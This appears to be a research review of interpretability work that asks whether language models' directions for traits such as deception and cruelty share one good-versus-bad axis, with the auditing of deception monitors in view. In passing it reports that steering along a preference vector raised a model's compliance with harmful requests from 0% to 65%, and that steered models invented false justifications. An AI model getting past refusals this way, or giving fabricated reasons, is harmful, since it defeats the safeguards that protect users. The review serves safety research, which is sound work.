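Adding up the scores of several monitors increases the share of variance that comes from a general factor. Psychologists measure this share with hierarchical omega, which *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025) describes as the share of a total score's variance due to the general factor alone. If six standardised monitor scores correlate with one another at 0.5, their sum has a variance of 21, of which the general factor supplies $(6\sqrt{0.5})^2 = 18$. The general factor would therefore account for 86% of the variance in a combined alarm, compared with 50% in each monitor.

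### How centring can delete the shared component

Most PCA software first subtracts the mean of the vectors it receives. This is usually sensible for raw activations, but for trait directions the mean may be the component the researcher is looking for.

Suppose the directions for deception, sycophancy and cruelty are (2, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 1), where the first number encodes badness. Each pair has a cosine of 0.8, and the first component of PCA without centring captures 87% of the total squared length. Centring subtracts the mean, (2, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which sets the first number to zero in all three directions. The deception direction, for example, becomes (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The cosines fall to −0.5, and PCA now returns two components that each capture 50% of the variance, neither of which involves badness.

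Centring removes much less of the good-versus-bad component when the set contains both good and bad items. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. The first principal component still explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness for the 45 emotions that had them. Joy and fear lie on opposite sides of the mean, so their difference survives the subtraction. If the study had covered only unpleasant emotions, subtracting the mean would have removed much of the valence.

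Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts or training to raise one of 24 propensities at a time in three models, then measured how the others changed. Some changes occurred whichever propensity was raised, so the researchers subtracted the average change before their factor analysis. Three factors then accounted for about half the variance. The subtraction would have removed any effect common to every target, but a good-versus-bad factor should largely have survived because the 24 propensities include both prosocial and antisocial ones. The result is therefore evidence that behaviour varies along more than one axis.

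### How the choice of poles changes the cosines

Reversing the sign of a calmness direction gives a direction for agitation. *PERSONA* reports a cosine of −0.714 between calm and careless and +0.751 between calm and dependable. If the calm vector were reversed to represent agitation, its cosine would be +0.714 with careless and −0.751 with dependable.

If three unit direction vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.5, the squared length of their mean is 0.67. Reversing one of them changes two of the cosines to −0.5 and reduces the squared length to 0.22. The first component of uncentred PCA accounts for 67% of the total squared length in both cases, because a reversed vector lies on the same axis. Centred PCA can give a different result after the reversal, because the mean it subtracts has changed.

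The opposite error is to reverse directions until most cosines are positive and then report uniform positive overlap as a discovery. But reversing one trait flips two of the three cosines in any trio that includes it, so the product of the three never changes sign. If that product is negative, no choice of poles makes all three positive. Six traits have 15 pairwise cosines, and a researcher can set the signs of only five independently by choosing poles, which leaves ten signs that carry information.

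The safest course is to fix the poles before computing any cosines, for example by asking people which end of each trait is worse. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) similarly uses anchor emotions, chosen before any comparison, to orient principal components, whose signs are also arbitrary.

### Evaluation in human judgements

Psychologists encountered the same problem in people's ratings of objects, groups and one another. *Integrating the stereotype content model (warmth and competence)* (Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt, 2013) describes how Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate many things on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Factor analysis repeatedly gave evaluation as the first factor, followed by potency and activity. In-Mind's *Social Judgment* describes a halo effect in judgements of individuals, in which someone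 who judges a person to be warm tends to judge that person competent too. Both findings suggest a single good-versus-bad axis.

In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues asked students to sort 64 traits into groups likely to occur in the same person. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places dissimilar items far apart on a map. Two dimensions fitted the map well, which complicates the idea of a single good–bad axis. One was social good–bad, with traits such as warm and sociable at the good end, and the other was intellectual good–bad, with traits such as intelligent and skilful.

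Kervyn and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by asking 73 US adults how most Americans view 23 social groups. Ratings of overall goodness correlated at 0.80 with warmth and 0.48 with competence. Warmth and competence correlated at only 0.11 with each other. Overall evaluation therefore ran diagonally between warmth and competence, two nearly independent kinds of goodness. Potency ran along the other diagonal, from warm but incompetent groups to cold but competent ones.

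### The 385-trait study

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's trait directions have the same structure as human impressions. The human ratings came from an online quiz where 3.4 million anonymous raters placed fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. After filtering, the researchers had average ratings of 2,000 characters on 414 scales. They then correlated every pair of scales across the characters. Cruel and gloomy, for example, would be close if characters rated as cruel also tended to be rated as gloomy.

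For the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they built one direction per scale as follows.

1. Another model wrote ten everyday scenarios in which people at the two poles would act differently.
2. Qwen answered each scenario in the role of a character with an extreme rating, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". Five characters per pole and three answers per scenario gave 150 answers for each pole.
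3. As in the usual recipe, a judge model filtered the answers, and the direction is the difference between the two poles' average activations, here at layer 20. On a sample, human annotators agreed with the intended pole for 79% of the answers that passed the filter.

This gave 385 usable directions. The researchers then compared the model's table of trait similarities with the human one. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the two tables correlated at 0.765. Shuffling the traits gave correlations around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Near-synonyms explain little of the correlation, since it was still 0.708 after the researchers excluded pairs from the same near-synonym cluster.

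The directions also carried over to other text, though less strongly. The researchers scored lines spoken by 256 characters whom Qwen had not played, and compared each character's profile with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 across all 385 traits. Where the profiles differed most from the ratings, the scores reflected how a character talks. For example, Little John's blunt lines scored as cold, although people rate him as a warm companion.

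The first principal component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. The first separates traits such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague, while the second separates warm–cold, kind–cruel and forgiving–vengeful. Geng and colleagues identify the two components with Rosenberg's intellectual and social dimensions.

A short mean direction and a near-zero average cosine don't rule out a dominant common direction here, because the order of the poles was arbitrary. The scales include both joyful–miserable and cruel–kind. The study also reports that the mean of the 385 directions is 6.8% as long as a typical direction and that the average cosine is 0.003, and it concludes from this that no common direction dominates. But if the signs were random, the mean would have a relative length of about $1/\sqrt{385}$, or 5.1%, however strongly the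 traits overlapped. The overlap is large, since the study's effective number of dimensions, 5.16, implies a typical cosine of about 0.44 in size if the directions have similar lengths. The average is near zero because positive and negative cosines cancel.

The role-played characters are a more serious weakness. The researchers chose them by their human ratings, and a character picked for being cunning may also be cold, arrogant and clever, so the directions could pick up the human pattern from these characters. To test this, the researchers repeated the extraction with trait words alone. On the 220 traits that worked under every prompt, the correlation with the human table was 0.635, compared with 0.775 when they used both characters and trait words. Much of the agreement, but not all of it, therefore remains without the characters. With trait words alone, however, Qwen produced too few clear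 answers for the harmful pole on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, which Geng and colleagues attribute to its safety training.

### Why two evaluative dimensions count against one axis

In Qwen, ignorance and cruelty load on different components, which are at right angles to each other. If the model encoded every trait mainly as good or bad, the two traits would lie close together, since both are bad. One could still draw a diagonal between the components and call it overall evaluation, as Kervyn and colleagues did for people. A diagonal halfway between them would hold (37 + 22)/2, or 29.5%, of the variance. But the opposite diagonal, which separates cold competence from warm incompetence, would hold just as much, so good versus bad would account for only half of the variance in that plane.

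The model's agreement with people also extends beyond one good-versus-bad axis. When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from every direction, the correlation with the human table fell from 0.765 to 0.614. If the agreement came only from that axis, the correlation would have nearly disappeared.

Human ratings from the same quiz have a similar structure. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a first dimension from fool to hero, explaining 24.4% of the variance, and a second from angel to demon, explaining 20.4%. According to *Ousiometrics* (2021), the hero and demon directions in these ratings are at right angles rather than opposite, so a capable villain can score high on both.

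Geng and colleagues studied only one model, but Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, provide some support from two Llama models and an OLMo model. They had each model write messages from users with paired traits, such as "caring, unintelligent", and trained probes to recover the user's warmth and competence. Because they crossed the two traits almost evenly, a single score could classify at most one of them with more than 75% accuracy. Their warmth probes reached 80–90% and their competence probes 75–85%. The margin for competence is small, but a single axis would be unlikely to produce both results.

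There are two reasons for caution. One is that the first component in Qwen also separates a large vocabulary from a small one, so part of it may reflect formal versus casual writing rather than intellectual merit. The other is that safety researchers mostly monitor traits of one kind. Deception, cruelty and manipulation all belong near the bad end of the social dimension, so a single axis could dominate among those three even though there are two dimensions across 385 traits.

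### How many components to keep

PCA returns components even from noise, so each one needs a baseline. The old rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the average for a correlation matrix, keeps too many. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a second eigenvalue of 1.49 across six AI benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, 5% of the shuffles gave a second eigenvalue above 1.92, so 1.49 was within the range expected from noise.

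This comparison is known as parallel analysis. In the version in *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), a component stays only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile from 500 random datasets of the same size. For trait directions, purely random vectors set too low a bar. The largest component of 385 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would hold about

$$\frac{\left(1+\sqrt{385/3584}\right)^2}{385} \approx 0.5\%$$

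of the squared length. In Qwen, components 3 to 21 average about 1.6% each, so many minor ones would pass.

Shuffling each entry of the activation separately gives a baseline that depends on the coordinates, though it seems more realistic. If all the variation lies along the first of two coordinates, shuffling each coordinate leaves that variation in place, so the observed component does not exceed the baseline. After the same data are rotated by 45 degrees, shuffling breaks the link between the two coordinates and the baseline falls by half, so the observed component exceeds it. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) shows that a rotation that leaves the model's outputs unchanged can therefore change the result of this kind of parallel analysis.

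Shuffling the trait labels, as for single cosines, avoids both problems. It also accounts for the cosines of about 0.5 that arise by chance when all the directions subtract the same neutral texts. With cosines that high, one axis would hold about 58% of the squared length of six meaningless directions, the same share as for six traits that truly overlap with cosines of 0.5.

A large first component can also hide smaller ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes how a strong signal raises the shuffled baseline too, so weaker components no longer exceed it. The usual remedy is to remove the first component and repeat the comparison on what remains.

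Variance shares from small sets of vectors need careful interpretation because the vectors span so few dimensions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) points out that six centred vectors span only five dimensions, so two components would hold 40% of the variance even if it were spread evenly. The study's figures of 55–75% are less impressive against that baseline.

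Resampling the traits shows whether the shared component depends on one or two of them. The standard bootstrap draws traits with replacement, which creates duplicates with a cosine of 1. For six traits with pairwise cosines of 0.5, these duplicates raise the first component's average share from 58% to at least 65%. Leaving out one or two traits at a time avoids duplicates, but by the formula above, the share is still slightly higher for a smaller set. Average cosines or general-factor loadings are therefore better than this share for comparing subsets.

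### How the choice of traits determines the answer

No baseline corrects for a one-sided choice of traits. Suppose social traits have cosines of 0.5 with one another, intellectual traits do too, and every social trait is at right angles to every intellectual one. With three traits from each group, PCA gives two components of 33% each. With five social traits and one intellectual trait, it gives one component of 50% and another of 17%. A researcher would therefore report two axes in the first case and one dominant axis in the second for the same model.

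Rosenberg's result has this weakness because his team chose 39 of the 64 traits to allow comparison with an earlier study that had already separated warmth from other qualities (Connor et al., 2024). Connor et al. instead let 2,188 people describe 1,000 Facebook profile pictures in their own words. Parallel analysis suggested 14 factors, which included age, adventurousness and fitness as well as sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness.

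The same happens with directions in language models. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used personas that included refusal, frustration, national cultures and writing in emoji. The first component reflected how far a persona constrains behaviour, the second cultural identity and the third writing style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a large set of roles, and its first component instead appears to measure distance from the model's default assistant persona.

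Comparing the directions of trait vectors can also miss a component that the traits share in behaviour. Yap's five agentic vectors mostly changed one disposition, yet no two of them had a cosine above 0.086. With cosines that small, the first principal component could account for at most 27% of the vectors' total squared length, compared with 20% if they were all at right angles.

The useful traits for auditing a deception monitor are therefore the ones it will have to tell apart in practice. Besides manipulation and cruelty, these should include faults without malice, such as carelessness and vagueness, and traits such as bluntness that can be unpleasant without being dishonest.

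## Testing whether the shared component is an evaluation of good and bad

Scherbakov and colleagues named the largest dimension of their thousand directions "valence" because opposites such as collaboration and sabotage lie at its ends. But an axis for conflict, or for gentle versus harsh wording, could have the same concepts at its ends. To find out what a shared component encodes, a researcher needs experiments in which these explanations predict different results.

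### Three criteria for an evaluative axis

Gilg and colleagues explain the difference between describing and evaluating with the example of ice cream. A model may represent ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation and can change with the circumstances. They set three criteria for an evaluative representation of a model's preferences. Slightly widened, these apply to any proposed good-versus-bad axis:

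1. Its scores predict the model's judgements or choices in many domains, including some that played no part in building it.
2. Its scores change when the model's evaluation changes, even though the content stays the same.
3. Steering along it changes what the model approves of or chooses.

A detector of violent content would partly meet the first criterion, because models judge most violent things to be bad. It would fail the second criterion when the model played a character who enjoys violence. The third criterion excludes signals that the model computes but does not use in judging or choosing.

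The second criterion is the hardest to test, because text that differs in evaluation usually differs in wording too. *Negative Before Positive* kept the topic the same and changed the outcome, so that a user reported being either accepted to a PhD programme or rejected. In three small models, good news made warm replies more likely and bad news made them less likely in 69% to 85% of the pairs. Topic detection can't explain this result, although detecting words like "rejected" could.

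The same study also looked for the layer with the largest effect on the reply, by copying activations from the emotional prompt into a neutral one. The effect peaked at 14–27% of the model's depth for bad news and at 53–66% for good news. This difference would count against a single axis at a single layer, unless the researchers kept the sign when they picked the largest change. Bad news lowers the measured score, so in that case its "peak" would be the layer where copying lowered the score least.

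Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered a model without changing the text it read. The model first wrote twelve short passages without steering, six about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then fed the same text back in, adding a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant states only at the tokens about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

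In five of seven models, the choice shifted towards the zone with the pleasant activations and away from the zone with the unpleasant ones, and random directions had much smaller effects. The shift was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the models seem to have attached the good or bad quality to the zone itself. This is strong evidence for the third criterion. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the experiment changed the evaluation by intervening on the activations and did not show that the direction's score changes when a model's evaluation changes without intervention.

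### The valence-assent axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a general evaluative axis without starting from traits. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked for its opinion in two formats. The model either answered A for support or B for opposition, or gave a rating from 0 to 9. They took 134 statements on which the model's support and opposition were roughly balanced, ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the activations at the last token before the answer, and used the first component as the axis. The balance matters because PCA picks out what varies most, and the model's verdict would vary little if it supported nearly every statement.

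The axes from the two formats were most similar at layer 28 of 48, where they correlated at 0.761. At that layer, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations, and its scores correlated at 0.892 with the model's verdict. No other component's correlation with the verdict exceeded 0.3 in absolute value.

The researchers then compared this axis with the axes from two other tasks, which were also the first components of the activations. In one task, the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative. In the other, it judged whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order" were right or wrong. The scores correlated at 0.964 for the words, 0.995 for the letters, and 0.988 in a further test with sums. Lu and colleagues named it the valence-assent axis because it seemed to cover both what is good and what the model accepts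 as true.

Steering had equally broad effects. Pushing the model along the axis made it rate news headlines as more positive, although no headlines were used to build the axis. It also made the model choose "correct" over "incorrect" more often, but hardly affected its choice between "apple" and "banana".

When pushed towards a false answer, the model often made up reasons for it. For example, it wrote that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet because "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their biological relationship when pushed towards "yes".

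The study repeated the main tests in eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Every model had an axis that was similar in both answer formats, and steering along it changed the model's judgements of values and headlines.

### Similar scores from different directions

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 are between scores, so they don't establish that "good" and "true" are one direction in the model. The supplement to the paper also compares the vectors themselves. In Qwen2.5-14B, the valence-assent axis had a correlation of 0.556 with the word-valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. For vectors with thousands of entries that average near zero, the correlation is almost the same as the cosine, so only about 31% of the valence-assent axis's squared length lies along word valence, and about 41% along truth.

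| Comparison with the valence-assent axis, across eight models | Correlation of scores | Correlation of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Word valence | 0.861–0.993 | 0.327–0.684 |
| Truth of alphabet statements | 0.741–0.999 | 0.382–0.804 |

Scores can agree this closely when most of the variation in the activations lies along one dimension, as with the two perpendicular directions whose scores correlated at 0.98. Just before the model gives one of two possible answers, that dimension may represent which answer it will give. Any direction with a sizable component along that dimension would then give nearly the same scores.

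The vector correlations are far above what chance would produce, so the three axes share a component. The steering evidence does not depend on correlated scores, but it cannot prove that two axes are identical, because a push along one axis raises the score on the other by the length of the push times their cosine. With a cosine of 0.56, the other score rises by more than half the length of the push.

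### An evaluation or a general "yes"

Every task in the study asks the model for a verdict, which is support or oppose, positive or negative, or right or wrong. The favourable answer is always also the affirmative one, and the researchers read the activations just before the model answers. The axis might therefore encode only whether the model is about to give an affirmative answer.

Lu and colleagues ran several controls that rule out some other explanations. The tests with letter answers and a rating scale show that the axis does not depend on the word "yes". Because A always meant support, the letter results alone could reflect a preference for the first option, but the rating scale puts the supportive end last. The test with neutral word pairs shows that steering does not simply push the model towards one option regardless of what the options are.

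The choice between valenced words is the best evidence that the shared component is not just a "yes" signal, because the prompt contained only the two words and no statement to accept or reject. But the pairs included "correct" and "incorrect", which are themselves verdicts. A separate result for pairs such as "gain" and "loss" would be more convincing.

Reversing the question would distinguish a push towards "yes" from a push towards "good". If the model had to say whether a headline is negative, a push towards "yes" would make it call more headlines negative, while a push towards "good" would make it call fewer negative. The study used no prompts in which the favourable and affirmative answers differ in this way.

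The results on the alphabet task suggest that the axis tracks assent more than truth. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. Gemma-2-9B judged only 51% of the statements correctly. The axis perfectly separated the statements it called "right" from those it called "wrong" (AUROC 1.00), but separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.706. Lu and colleagues partly accept this reading. They describe the axis as a control signal for assent and expect it to have little effect on a question such as 3 + 8, where there is nothing to endorse.

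Sycophancy can help test whether the shared component of the trait directions is an assent axis. A sycophantic reply agrees with the user, so it should lie towards the "yes" end of an assent axis, but at the bad end of a good-versus-bad axis, with cruelty and deception. If the sycophancy, cruelty and deception directions all point the same way along the shared component, assent probably doesn't explain it.

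### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues started from what a model chooses rather than from its opinions. They drew 6,000 tasks from real chats, instruction datasets, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. To turn the model's choices between pairs of tasks into utilities, they assumed that the utility of task $i$ has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is then

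$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have means one unit apart and standard deviations of 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better one 92% of the time.

Next they fitted a linear probe that predicts a task's utility from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the end of the user's message:

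$$\hat{\mu} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b.$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the preference vector, and $b$ is a constant. In Gemma-3-27B, the predictions correlated at 0.867 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.834 when the tasks came from a topic absent from the probe's training data. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872.

A probe could do well by detecting only the kind of task, without detecting any evaluation. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. The second probe did worse for both models, and the gap was larger on unseen topics.

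The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained on choices between tasks. The average scores of the two groups were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed. But the text encoder separated the statements about as well, so this result does not show that the vector measures an evaluation of good and bad.

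The tests of the second criterion are more informative. When Gilg and colleagues added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the scores of cheese-related tasks rose roughly in line with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). In a harder version, the prompt expressed a liking or dislike for cheese and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese, so the model could favor the subject but not the type of task, or the reverse. The correlation was still 0.86. They acknowledge that such prompts change the context as well as the evaluation, even though the task stays the same.

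The test of the sign change under the evil persona used 500 harmful requests paired with benign requests on the same topics. Each request came with an answer that carried it out, and the probe was read at the end of that answer. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 below benign ones under the default assistant and 1.15 above them under the evil persona. For the text encoder, which received the same conversations, including the persona prompt, the difference moved only from −3.23 to −1.01. A persona that claims to have subjective experience but isn't evil reduced the gap in the preference vector's scores without reversing it.

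The reversal was clear only in Gemma at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the answer in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not change sign. Gemma's true–false difference reversed when the persona was a compulsive liar, from 1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations. But an instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's true–false difference, so the harm result is stronger evidence.

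Steering with the preference vector strongly affected Gemma's choices. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At 6% of the average activation length, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they swapped the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random direction had no effect. The same vector controlled the choices of six other personas almost as well, and could make the evil persona choose a benign task. In a pilot with ten pairs, the vector had almost no effect on Qwen's choices, although it predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's.

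Gemma-3-27B is also one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of pleasantness on choice. This might mean that Gemma represents emotional tone and preference separately. However, Berg and Kaiser added their direction at layer 31, while the steering by Gilg and colleagues worked best between layers 17 and 26, so the difference in results may come from the choice of layer.

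Gemma's choices also involve directions other than the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations, 98–99% of the choices stayed the same. Directions at right angles to it also predicted utilities for familiar kinds of task, but not for new topics.

### Why the preference vector cannot be an evil direction

Malicious content should score high on an evil direction whoever produces it. But the preference vector encodes what the current persona favours, so such content scores low when the model is the default assistant and higher when the model plays a villain.

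The steering results support the same conclusion. On open-ended questions about the evil persona, adding the preference vector raised a judge's rating of the persona's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The vector did make the assistant more willing to do harmful tasks that it would normally refuse, raising compliance from 0% to 65%. A developer who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the vector encodes evil.

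Because of the sign change, directions built with persona instructions should contain less of the preference vector. This method takes the difference between a malicious character's descriptions of cruelty and a helpful character's descriptions of kindness. Both characters are doing what they favour, so both sets of answers should score fairly high on the preference vector, and subtraction should cancel much of the preference component. The cancellation would probably be incomplete, because the evil persona's gap in favour of harmful tasks was only a quarter as large as the assistant's gap against them. If a researcher instead supplies harmful and harmless answers to the default assistant and subtracts one average from the other, the resulting direction should contain a large component of what the assistant disfavours. A shared component that appears only with this second method may therefore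 be preference rather than badness.

A single preference vector may not cover every persona. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of seven personas. Each probe predicted the other personas' utilities better than the overlap in their preferences could explain, but the average cosine similarity between probes was only 0.09. When they trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the assistant's probe failed to predict the character's utilities, with a correlation of −0.10.

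### The value axis

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studied whether a model represents being on the right track. It uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the reward an agent can expect from its current state. A burglar with a plan that is likely to work is therefore in a high-value state, whether or not the plan is moral.

The researchers built the axis in Qwen3-8B from 300 invented conversations about a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has worked out the rule, the researchers take the next paragraph, average the activations over the tokens after the dash, and subtract the average over the tokens before it. The difference should reflect the moment when success becomes likely.

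At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated the later tokens from the earlier ones with an AUROC above 0.95, including for rules that were not used to build it. But a direction that encoded position in the paragraph would also do well, both in these tests and on the data used to build the axis, so the results on other material matter more.

Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether its answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Scores on the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answers were incorrect, the order reversed. Steering the model towards high value also made it say "yes" more often to the first question and less often to the second. This control, which the valence-assent axis lacks, rules out a simple "yes" signal here.

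The same push made the model less likely to backtrack with phrases such as "Wait" while solving a problem, and it led the model to write fewer comments in its code. Correct programs scored 1.05 standard deviations higher than programs with shuffled lines, but the difference between correct programs and those with realistic bugs was smaller.

To see whether training could change the scores, the researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one arbitrary word such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest score among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. Only the model's preference for the word had changed, as the second criterion requires. When a model had to use its preferred word to name things in a program, it also commented its code less, as if it were more confident in the solution.

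However, the increase appeared only when the word was in the model's own answer. When the word was an option in the user's message, adding the value axis barely changed how often the ten models tested ranked it first (19.3% to 20.2%). So the axis meets the third criterion for confidence and persistence, but not for choice.

Jiang and colleagues compared the value axis with a second direction from the same game, the boundary axis, which contrasts the paragraph after the first positive feedback with the paragraph that received it. After preference training, the preferred word ranked first more often on the boundary axis in both positions. Steering an option along this axis raised the model's rate of choosing that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the boundary axis encodes how good something is in general. It may therefore be a better candidate for a good-versus-bad axis than the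 value axis, although the evidence comes from tests with ten preferred words.

Real user prompts also show that high value differs from goodness. Among 57,432 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, the lowest scores went to questions such as "is Taiwan China?" and to a request for a paragraph about *Swan Lake*. The highest went to precise requests to extract information from a text. The *Swan Lake* request is not bad, but it has many acceptable answers, and the model may be less sure that its answer will succeed.

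### Comparing the three axes

| Axis | Built from | Meaning of a high score | Case that separates it from good versus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence-assent axis | Opinions on 134 statements | The model endorses the statement | A false statement that the model accepts scores high |
| Preference vector | Choices between pairs of tasks | The current persona favours the task | A harmful task outscores a benign one under the evil persona |
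| Value axis | A guessing game with feedback | The current approach seems likely to succeed | A harmless request about *Swan Lake* scores near the bottom |

When the default assistant helps with a harmless task and answers correctly, it is likely to endorse its answer, favour the task and be confident of success. These three could therefore correlate in ordinary use, and a shared component computed from such texts could reflect any of them.

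In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of research on pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, Williams (2026) suggests that an internal state that tracks good and bad might also be a preference, a judgement about value, a belief about someone else's feelings, or part of playing a role. In people too, these can occur with little or no matching feeling. Someone with an addiction may strongly want a thing and get little pleasure from it, and an actor can follow a character's pain without feeling any. Williams also notes that no one has directly tested the emotional valence axis in Claude by steering with it, since Sofroniew and colleagues steered only with vectors for particular emotions.

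No published work appears to measure the angles between the valence-assent axis, the preference vector and the value axis, or between any of them and directions for traits such as deception. The first two could be compared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because Lu and colleagues built the valence-assent axis in that model and Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe on it. Jiang and colleagues built the value axis in other models, so comparing it with either of the others would require rebuilding at least one axis in a different model. Such angles are not difficult to measure. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, reports cosines between the default assistant's average activation and many role and trait vectors.

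The closest published comparison involves a fourth candidate, from *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026). The study trained models to walk through a maze of emoji, some rewarded and others punished. The directions for rewarded and punished paths were nearly opposite. Steering towards punishment made the models backtrack, refuse and express uncertainty, much as steering towards low value made Qwen3-8B backtrack.

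This welfare axis is somewhat related to the main emotional valence component, but the two point in very different directions. According to Williams, the cosine between them was only 0.12, so projecting one onto the other keeps just 1.4% of its squared length. The rewarded and punished directions did fall on the expected sides of emotional valence, while matching vectors from the model before maze training did not.

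To identify a shared component $\mathbf{g}$, a researcher would need to build the candidate axes and the trait directions in one model, at the same layer and token position. Layer matters because the value axes before and after layer 13 of Qwen3-8B are almost at right angles. If $\mathbf{A}$ is a matrix whose columns are the candidate axes, each of length 1 like $\mathbf{g}$, the fraction of $\mathbf{g}$ that they jointly account for is

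$$R^2 = \mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,(\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{A})^{-1}\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{g}.$$

Suppose $\mathbf{g}$ has a cosine of 0.5 with the valence-assent axis and 0.4 with the preference vector, and these two have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. The formula gives 27%, whereas adding the squared cosines would give 41% because it counts their overlap twice. If activations vary mainly within about 60 dimensions, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate for Llama-3.1-8B suggests, two random axes in that space would account for about 3%. So 27% would be a real connection, but it would leave 73% of the shared component unexplained.

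## Checking other explanations of the overlap

Known evaluative axes may explain only part of a shared component, and the rest may have little to do with good and bad. At least four other explanations are plausible. The component may reflect distance from the default assistant, since a villain differs from the assistant as well as from a good person. It may reflect role-playing, if the researcher elicited every trait by telling the model to play a role. The bad answers may share a style, such as melodrama. Some bad traits also occur together in people and in text. Several of these explanations may hold for the same set of directions, so each needs its own check.

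### Distance from the default assistant

Post-training gives a chat model a default character that is helpful, calm and methodical. Cruel and deceptive characters differ from it, but so do pirates and poets. If a researcher builds every trait direction by subtracting ordinary assistant answers from answers in another character, the directions may overlap simply because none of the characters is the assistant.

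*The Assistant Axis* describes a way to measure this departure and applies it to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They used another language model to draw up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and to write five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for each.
2. The model under study answered 240 questions per role, spread over the five prompts in every combination, which gave 1,200 answers.
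3. A judge model separated answers that fully played the role from those that played it only partly. For each group with at least ten answers, the researchers averaged the activations over the answer tokens to get a role vector.
4. They also averaged the activations of the default assistant answering the same questions.

The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the mean of the $R$ fully played role vectors:

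$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{r}.$$

In a principal component analysis of the centred role vectors, it took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component ordered the roles almost identically in all three models (correlations above 0.92), and its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. The default assistant was almost at one extreme of this component, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine components.

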